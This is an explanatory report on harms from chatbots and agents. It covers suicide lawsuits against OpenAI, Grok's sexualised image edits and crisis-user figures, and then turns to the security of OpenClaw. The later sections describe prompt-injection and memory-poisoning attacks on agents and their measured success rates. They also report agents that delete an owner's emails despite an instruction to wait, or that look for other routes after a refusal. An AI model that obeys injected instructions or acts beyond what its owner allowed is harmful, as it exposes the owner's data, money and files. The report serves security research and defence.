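In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also say that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

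OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's answer says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argues his own "misuse" of the product contributed to the harm.

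Parts of both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations. This admission is about the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in this case.

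The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. It is handling the Raines' case together with others, which numbered 12 by June 2026. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects the legal standard OpenAI has to meet.

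On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general made related accusations in lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly that it presented harmful products as safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. These are allegations too, and the number of lawsuits doesn't make any one allegation more likely to be true, especially since the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages.

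### Grok's photo editor

The third case had more victims who never used the chatbot. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a feature for altering real photos with its chatbot, Grok. People asked Grok to undress women in photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, and Grok's account on X posted the results in public.

Two groups estimated how many images this produced. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted the images that Grok posted and estimated the share that sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated from it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

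| Estimate | Period | Images by Grok | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The New York Times | 9 days | 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million of women (41%) |
| CCDH | 11 days | 4.6 million | About 3.0 million of men, women or children (65%) |

The estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports a third study, in which AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. A person in minimal attire isn't necessarily sexualised, but this result also suggests that making sexualised images was a common use of the feature.

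Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children, or one every 41 seconds. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the total wrong by about a fifth in either direction, with a low end of just over 18,000 images. Errors in judging people's ages from pictures could add to this uncertainty.

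X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The first change meant fewer people could abuse the feature, but paying users could still target anyone. The second applied to all users. Engadget reports that the separate Grok app could apparently still undress people afterwards, so restricting one product did not protect people from another built on the same chatbot.

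The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January into whether X had broken the law. Ofcom (2026) published its latest update on the case in October.

Before Grok offered this feature, open image models had already made such images much easier to produce, as Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. But someone using an open model had to find the software, get it working and then circulate the result. On X, anyone could make the request under a woman's own photo, and her followers might see the resulting image. Grok's feature added a great deal of harm by making such images effortless to create and showing them in public.

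### How many users are in crisis?

Individual cases don't show how common a problem is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so even small percentages mean a very large number of people.

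| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to find enough real cases. Suppose 0.10% of users are in crisis, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.10% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.18% of users, and more than half of those flagged would not be in crisis.

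These figures show how many people depend on ChatGPT responding well, but they don't show that it caused anyone's distress. People in crisis look for someone to talk to, so even a perfectly designed chatbot with 800 million users would hear from many of them. To measure the harm that ChatGPT adds, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without it.

### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

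*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial on this question by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation: any topic the participant liked, daily personal topics such as gratitude, or daily impersonal topics such as history.

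After four weeks, participants overall were very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible explanations.

People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it, so a participant whose friends had moved away during the month might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The finding is a good reason to pay attention to heavy users, but it doesn't prove that cutting their time would help them.

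The researchers assigned each participant a version of the chatbot, and the more human-like versions were not consistently more harmful. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who used text, and were slightly less lonely. These advantages faded with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

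Comparing people at equal amounts of use may make the voice versions look less harmful than they are. Participants spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If the extra time does harm, the comparison leaves out the harm the voice causes by increasing use.

Participants who discussed personal topics were also slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. A company that protected only people who confide in its chatbot could therefore miss some who rely on it for everyday help.

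The trial provides little evidence about people like those in the lawsuits. Its participants were 40 years old on average, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Character.AI's users average 120 minutes a day, according to the states' figures. The trial was far too small to study rare emergencies. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 participants would have had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

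### Company for isolated people

For some people, talking to a chatbot late at night may be better than having no one to talk to. Fang and colleagues cite four earlier works that link even short-term chatbot use to benefits such as less loneliness. One of these works also suggests that chatbot use could help prevent suicide. They also cite research in which people who saw a chatbot as more human-like often reported better social health. A rule against human-like chatbots would take these benefits away from people who need them.

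The slight fall in loneliness is weaker support, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Users' enthusiasm is also unreliable evidence, since people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, and a lonely person may like a chatbot that gradually replaces their friends.

Still, the same product can help many users and seriously harm a few. If a chatbot makes a million people a little less lonely and contributes to ten deaths, a study of average effects will find a benefit. Whether the deaths were avoidable then matters more than the average. If a company can prevent them by changing the design, it doesn't have to choose between helping the lonely users and protecting those at risk.

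OpenAI's internal testing suggests that some protections have very little downside for ordinary users. The company developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. The tests found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without the summaries. An outright ban is harder to justify on these grounds. Character.AI's restriction on under-18s protects some teenagers from damaging relationships, but it also takes the chatbot away from isolated teenagers who were using it without trouble.

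### Which design choices have a measured effect?

Plaintiffs and regulators often blame a product's design as a whole, but a company has to decide which part to change. The evidence of harm is stronger for some design choices than for others.

| Design choice | How it can do harm | Measured effect in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training on user approval | Rewards flattery | Flattery rose noticeably after several changes at once; no count of people harmed |
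| Memory | Builds on a user's earlier beliefs | Made flattery worse in some cases; no evidence of a general increase |
| Persona | Encourages attachment | The engaging voice lengthened daily use by 11% over the neutral one |
| Long sessions | Safeguards may weaken | Over 95% reliability in OpenAI's test of long conversations after retraining |
| Age checks | Weak checks admit children | None |
| Crisis referral | Poor referral leaves people without help | Poor replies fell by 65% on suicide and self-harm, after several changes at once |
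| Public sharing | Spreads abusive images | Millions of images in days; no comparison with private use |

Memory can also protect people. If someone mentions suicide in one conversation and asks a worrying question in the next, a chatbot with no memory of the first may treat the second as harmless. OpenAI has said it is researching ways to carry these warning signs across conversations. Removing memory to reduce attachment could make a chatbot worse at recognising danger.

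A persona can mislead people as well as attract them. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot generated a fake medical licence. A Lebanese father suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, introduced dark ideas and failed to end the conversation when the boy talked about suicide. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father believes these exchanges persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. ChatGPT wasn't sold as a companion, so rules that cover only companion apps might not apply to cases like this.

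Age checks can address only part of the problem. About 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts belong to people who gave an age under 18, and the true number is probably higher because children can lie about their age. A better check would find more of them, but if a company made its chatbot safer only for teenagers, adults would still have the old version. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a group of lawsuits that includes claims over five deaths. Three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

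The most detailed measurements are of replies to people in distress. In 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's main model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In live use, replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards became about 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those where users showed emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations saw smaller improvements, of 52% and 42% respectively.

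OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures describe the chatbot's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI made several changes together, so these results don't show how much the hotlines or the break reminders contributed. On its hardest suicide and self-harm conversations, the new model still failed 9% of the time by OpenAI's automated grading. That rate can't be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

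OpenAI has also begun sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. If so, a person in crisis may be safer with a more capable model, and a company that reserved its best models for paying or vetted customers would need to make an exception for emergencies.

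## How risky are open agent tools that run on a person's own computer?

An agent on a person's own computer can delete files or send money by mistake, and a stranger who gets it to read a malicious message may be able to steer it. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent these harms, because the account holder is usually the victim. Much of the evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread quickly in early 2026.

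### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software in November 2025 and named it OpenClaw at the end of January. He built it in a few weeks by having AI write the code, with little testing or attention to security, according to a May 2026 chronology in the Russian magazine Xakep.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub by 2 March 2026 and more than 330,000 by May. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it. The security company Bitsight found 679 installations exposed to the internet on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. That count leaves out installations that outsiders can't reach, so it shows rapid growth but not the total number of users.

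OpenClaw appeals to people because they can text it from a phone and have it sort email, arrange meetings or write a report. They can also choose the model and keep files on their own computer instead of uploading them all to a company. But an agent needs access to a mailbox to sort it, so much of the risk comes from the same access that makes the agent useful.

### From a message to an action

A program called the gateway runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. If the owner writes, "Tell me if anyone cancels today's meeting," the gateway passes the message to the right conversation. OpenClaw then combines it with saved notes and instructions and sends everything to a model. The model can be rented from a company, as Claude is, or run on the owner's computer.

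The model might output a request to open the mailbox. OpenClaw opens it and sends the emails back to the model, which then outputs the next step. The model only produces text, and the framework controls whether that text leads to any action. Unless the owner sets limits, the tools run with the owner's privileges, so the agent can delete any file the owner can.

OpenClaw also keeps files from one session to the next. Its memory holds facts and preferences, while identity files describe the owner and the agent's rules of behaviour. Skills are add-on packages of instructions for new tasks, sometimes with program code. An owner has to tell OpenClaw only once where to send invoices, but a false note about where to send them also carries over to later sessions.

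### What prompt injection is

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a recipe from a website, and the site's author has hidden a line in the page telling AI systems to finish with a poem about lobsters. If the summary ends with the poem, the prompt injection has worked. The model received that person's request and the hidden line together, and it treated both as instructions.

The poem is harmless, but the hidden line could instead tell an agent with access to email to forward the owner's inbox.

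Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user. The model's provider sees a request from a genuine customer to do something usually innocent, such as forward an email, so a filter that looks for questions about weapons or hacking won't flag it.

### MITRE's four cases

MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw soon after it became popular. On 9 February, it published its findings on four cases from the previous few weeks (MITRE, 2026). In each, security researchers found or demonstrated a weakness.

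| Date in 2026 | What the researchers showed | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were exposed to the internet, and an outsider could read stored credentials and command the agent | Installation settings |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill could run any code on the user's computer | The public skill registry |
| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer | A flaw in the gateway |
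| 3 February | A web page could make the agent run a program and plant lasting instructions | Prompt injection and stored instructions |

According to Xakep, the control panels had a design fault. OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same computer, and a common configuration mistake made all internet traffic look local. Not every exposed panel was defenceless, though. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly checked several dozen by hand and found eight with no protection at all.

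The people who made the poisoned skill also exploited weaknesses in the registry's API, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A high download count makes a skill look trustworthy, but this count doesn't show how many people used the skill.

A more careful model would have helped most against the malicious web page, because that attack worked only if the model followed the page's hidden instructions. It would have made little difference to the exposed panels, where an outsider's commands looked like the owner's, or to the one-click attack, which went through the gateway and changed its settings. MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such tools may abuse trust, settings and autonomy rather than rely on programming errors alone.

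MITRE also criticised how OpenClaw handled memory. The software stored text from a website in the same way as a command from the owner, with no record of how far to trust it and no expiry date. The same agent read untrusted material and could use powerful tools, and it needed no approval for destructive actions. MITRE recommended separating these parts of the system, restricting tools when the agent works with untrusted material, and asking a person to approve risky steps.

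### Skills written by criminals

Criminals were already using skills to spread malicious software when MITRE published its report. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, had analysed more than 3,016 skills by 2 February and found malicious traits in hundreds of them. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traces 314 malicious skills to one publisher.

One of that publisher's skills was advertised as a source of financial data. The package contained almost no code, but its plain-English instructions told users to download and run another program during setup. The Mac version of that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. No antivirus program flagged the package. Traditional scanners look for harmful code, and the harmful part of this package was its instructions.

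*ClawdPwned* (2026), an academic audit, found a much smaller share, judging 49 of 2,556 public skills, about 2%, likely to be malicious. The single publisher's 314 skills made up about 10% of those that VirusTotal had analysed. One criminal who publishes many skills can change the percentage greatly, so the result depends on when researchers collect their sample and whether it includes that publisher. VirusTotal also used an AI model to classify skills, and some of those it flagged were badly written rather than malicious. Neither source counts the people who installed the skills.

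### What happens after someone poisons the files

Researchers have tried to work out how much of the danger comes from the model and how much from the framework around it. For *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) installed OpenClaw on a Mac Mini in April and connected it to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. Stripe, a payment service, was in test mode. They ran the same installation with four models.

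The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent could do serious harm, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent customer or deleting its own files. They first ran each scenario with clean files. Then they planted false information in the agent's memory or identity files, or installed a malicious skill, and ran it again, usually in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

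In one scenario, a false entry in the agent's memory indicated that the owner regularly approved batches of refunds. The agent then treated a request for the "usual" refunds as routine and paid them, whereas with clean files it asked for confirmation first.

| State of the agent's files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean files | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
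| False memories | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Altered identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Malicious skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 68.3% |

The choice of model mattered. Across the three kinds of poisoning, Opus 4.6 took the harmful action 44% of the time, about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But Opus with poisoned files was more dangerous than Gemini, the worst performer, with clean files.

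Malicious skills show why a better model has only a limited effect. Opus followed a skill's harmful instructions in 2 of 60 runs when they were written as text, but when they were hidden in program code, it ran the code in all 70 runs. OpenClaw let Opus run the code without having to read it, so Opus never judged whether it was safe. GPT-5.4 sometimes inspected the code first and refused, but still ran it 77% of the time.

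The percentages come from a small set of cases. Opus's 10% with clean files is 6 of 60 runs, which covered the same 12 scenarios five times each. The researchers also planted the false information themselves, so the results show what happens after an attacker has reached the files, not how often real attackers reach them.

### Learning or safety?

An obvious defence is to stop the agent from changing its own memory and identity files. When Wang, Tu and colleagues told the agent to be cautious about such changes and wait for its owner's approval, the share of poisoning attempts that succeeded fell from 87% to 5%.

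Legitimate updates fell almost as sharply, from 100% to about 6%. The agent would no longer record a shop's refund policy or a new contact's details. Sonnet accepted slightly more malicious changes (16.8%) than legitimate ones (13.2%), so the instruction had made it reject most changes of both kinds without making it better at recognising an attack.

An owner could still approve legitimate updates one at a time, so the trade-off is less severe in practice than in these figures. But someone who has to approve dozens a day may stop reading them, and an agent that never remembers anything is much less useful.

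Recording where each note came from might work better. OpenClaw could then immediately save a note the owner dictated and hold one from a website for approval. This would address MITRE's complaint about memory, but Wang, Tu and colleagues didn't test it, and it would fail if an attacker could impersonate the owner.

Unlike the file protection, a safety checklist that the agent had to go through before acting left it free to learn. On Sonnet 4.5, the checklist cut the success rate of attacks through false memories from 89% to 18%, and of attacks through identity files from 85% to 9%. Malicious skills still succeeded 64% of the time because their hidden code ran without any check by the model. The researchers had to load the checklist at the start of each session because the agent rarely consulted it otherwise.

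### The same model in two frameworks

Several companies have built their own agents from OpenClaw, so researchers at Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom could test different frameworks with the same model. In April, they gave six frameworks 205 harmful tasks that covered every stage of a cyberattack (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*).

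They ran OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They also tested KimiClaw, Moonshot's cloud-hosted version of OpenClaw, with the same Kimi model.

| Harmful task | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreading through a network | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Sending stolen data out | 0 of 15 (0%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
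| All 13 kinds of task | 40 of 205 (20%) | 50 of 205 (24%) | 84 of 205 (41%) |

Changing the model inside OpenClaw added 10 successful attacks, while keeping the model but moving it from OpenClaw to KimiClaw added 34. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the larger increase mainly to KimiClaw's freer use of tools and its greater persistence over many steps. However, the model sent out stolen data three times in OpenClaw and never in KimiClaw.

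The difference between the two frameworks is more reliable than the difference in data theft between the two models. If the frameworks were equally safe, a gap as large as 1 of 12 against 8 of 12 would arise by chance in only about 1 in 100 comparisons. A gap like 0 of 15 against 3 of 15 would arise in more than 1 in 5 comparisons even if the models were equally safe, so the data theft result is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 mini is safer than Kimi K2.5.

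The overall success rates also overstate the danger. With either model, more than half of OpenClaw's successful tasks involved gathering information, such as listing a computer's network connections. Attackers do this before moving further into a network, but people also do it to fix a faulty internet connection. Comparing OpenClaw with the other frameworks doesn't settle the question either. QClaw, made by Tencent, had the highest overall rate at 55%, but it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so its score reflects a different model as well as a different framework.

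### A stranger in the group chat

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) provides the clearest example of a framework undermining a careful model. It tested prompt injection on a live OpenClaw installation with five models and 169 attacks, delivered through group chats, emails, documents and web pages. The attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

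All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. When a stranger in the group wrote to the agent, OpenClaw passed the message to the model with the same label as the owner's instructions, so the model couldn't reliably tell a stranger's orders from the owner's. OpenClaw labeled text from emails and web pages differently, as tool output.

These 15 cases made up most of the 18 successful attacks on Opus. Only 1 of the 50 attacks by email worked, and none of the 50 through documents on the computer did. Correcting the label might have prevented most of Opus's failures without any change to the model, although Zhao and colleagues didn't try this. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 31 of the 46 successful attacks came through other routes, so a better model would have helped more.

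### Permission outside the model

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a program that checked each action before OpenClaw carried it out. The program could allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27% to zero. During ordinary work, the program interrupted only 9 of 899 actions.

This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the defence with only one model and wrote some of the rules to protect the same things their attacks targeted, such as the cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who knew the rules could look for gaps, and stricter rules would interrupt more ordinary work.

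A check outside the model can also prevent accidents. In early 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting. TechTarget reports that it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway, and that she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. Yue's instruction was text that the model could lose or misinterpret. If OpenClaw itself had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, the model's mistake would not have deleted any emails.

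A simple calculation shows the benefit of tighter permissions. Suppose an agent receives ten malicious emails a year and each successful attack costs its owner $5,000. Zhao and colleagues' email attacks succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex and 2% against Opus.

| Model | Agent can make payments and send any file | Agent can do neither without approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $10,000 | $200 |
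| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,000 | $20 |

The right-hand column assumes that these limits reduce the damage from each successful attack to $100. The number of emails and the costs are invented, and real attackers would adapt. In this example, restricting what the agent can do saves more than switching to the better model, and doing both saves the most. The restrictions also make the agent less convenient, so many owners may prefer to leave them off.

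### What later versions fixed

OpenClaw's developers have fixed specific flaws quickly. According to TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*, version 2026.1.29 fixed the one-click takeover that MITRE described. The security company Oasis then found that a malicious website could also take control of the gateway by guessing its password. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that this attack needed no skills or other add-ons, and that the developers released a fix within 24 hours.

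OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, addresses the exposed control panels. Its installer stops if a network setup would let outsiders reach OpenClaw without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026).

The security firm Trail of Bits also audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that recent versions, including 2.0, fix every flaw the developers could act on. Several of the flaws involved permissions that OpenClaw checked at the start of a task but didn't enforce properly in later steps. An agent that works for hours needs repeated checks because its owner may withdraw permission while it is working.

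Other problems remained in late 2026. OpenClaw 2.0 lets several people share an agent, but its makers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, so people who don't trust each other shouldn't rely on them. The sandbox, which isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer, is still off by default.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 180 security reports on OpenClaw's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts from January to July. Developers had closed 137 of the GitHub reports by the time the researchers collected them. The same kinds of failure recurred, especially weak access controls and leaks of private data, and the researchers concluded that OpenClaw often fails to separate trusted from untrusted material. They relied on reports from users and developers, and didn't check whether an attacker could exploit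 each reported flaw.

The experiments with poisoned files, different frameworks and group chats predate version 2.0 and used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their exact percentages may be out of date. But a new model can't inspect code that the framework runs without showing it to the model, and prompt injection remains possible wherever an agent reads outsiders' text and can act on it. In March, O'Reilly, by then OpenClaw's security adviser, said there was "no perfectly secure set-up", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

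Fixes also reach people more slowly than with a hosted chatbot. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user within about a day. OpenClaw's developers wrote their fix for the password flaw just as fast, but it protected only the owners who installed it.

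## Who controls an agent: the model company, the tool maker or the user?

API access and open agent tools overlap, because an open agent usually calls its model through an API. For example, Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers and the user each control part of an OpenClaw agent that runs on Claude.

According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*, an owner can connect to Anthropic's models by entering an API key and paying for each request, or by reusing a login for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Either way, Anthropic receives the requests and its safeguards apply. For example, if Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines a hacking request sent with an API key, the request goes to the older Sonnet 5. But OpenClaw, not Anthropic, controls whether a command needs approval before it runs on the owner's computer.

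Suppose the agent deletes a folder. Anthropic can see the command in the model's output, but it can't check the computer to see whether the folder held old downloads or the only copy of someone's thesis. If a malicious skill runs hidden code that never passes through the model, Anthropic may see no sign of it. OpenClaw's developers may see even less, because OpenClaw stores each session's records on the owner's disk. They choose the default settings, but may learn how an agent behaved only if someone reports a problem.

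### Three ways to supply an agent

A model company can run the whole agent on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes how ChatGPT Agent browses the web from a virtual computer and asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying. ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent in the survey that cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website check that a visit really came from it.

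A company can also supply an agent that works on the user's own machine, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The company chooses the starting limits, and the user can loosen them. Codex starts without network access, in a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project's folder.

An independent tool such as OpenClaw leaves the most decisions to its owner.

| | Hosted by the model company | Company's agent on the user's machine | Independent open tool |
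|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Code, Codex | OpenClaw |
| Who sets permissions? | Company sets limits; user approves sensitive steps | Company sets defaults; user or employer can change them | Tool maker sets defaults; user can change them |
| Who sees actions? | Company and user | User; company sees model traffic and usage data | User, through local logs; model company sees only model traffic |
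| Who can stop it? | Company or user | User; company can cut off the model | User; model company can cut off its own model |
| Who can patch it? | Company, for everyone at once | Company, by updating each computer | Tool maker writes the fix; user installs it |

The control shown in the bottom right of the table is weaker than it looks. An OpenClaw owner who loses access to Claude can switch to a model from OpenAI, Alibaba, MiniMax or Z.ai. Even the user may lack a reliable way to stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four agents that act autonomously.

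### Do people read what they approve?

Users have some say in all three arrangements, often through permission prompts, where they approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most requests are routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones.

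Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Still, many ordinary users skip the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or let shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The time the prompts take helps explain why. A developer who got 100 prompts a day and spent 15 seconds on each would lose 25 minutes.

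Evidence from outside the company also suggests that people pay little attention to approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't fully protect them, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it hands over.

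Knowing about the danger didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Their sample came from social media and a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

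Some approval prompts give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it runs any commands hidden inside the script.

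Refusing an agent's request may not stop it, because agents look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests and then watched the agent try a different approach, without knowing whether it still respected the limit. Other practitioners found that an agent stayed inside the folder they had allowed but did more than they had asked. Permissions usually cover a file or a command, but the user may also care about what the agent uses that access for.

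### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces the need for permission prompts by letting the agent act freely within fixed limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut the number of these prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The protection depends on someone setting the limits correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox also can't prevent harm through access that the user has granted on purpose, such as when an agent allowed to send email sends the wrong message.

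OpenClaw's makers favored convenience when they set the defaults for running commands. As of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on an owner's own machine without approval prompts by default, which it calls "intentional UX" (user experience). The sandbox was also off by default, so an owner who changed nothing had neither protection. The defaults are stricter about who can reach the agent. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the agent does not act on the message. The project also supplies a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings.

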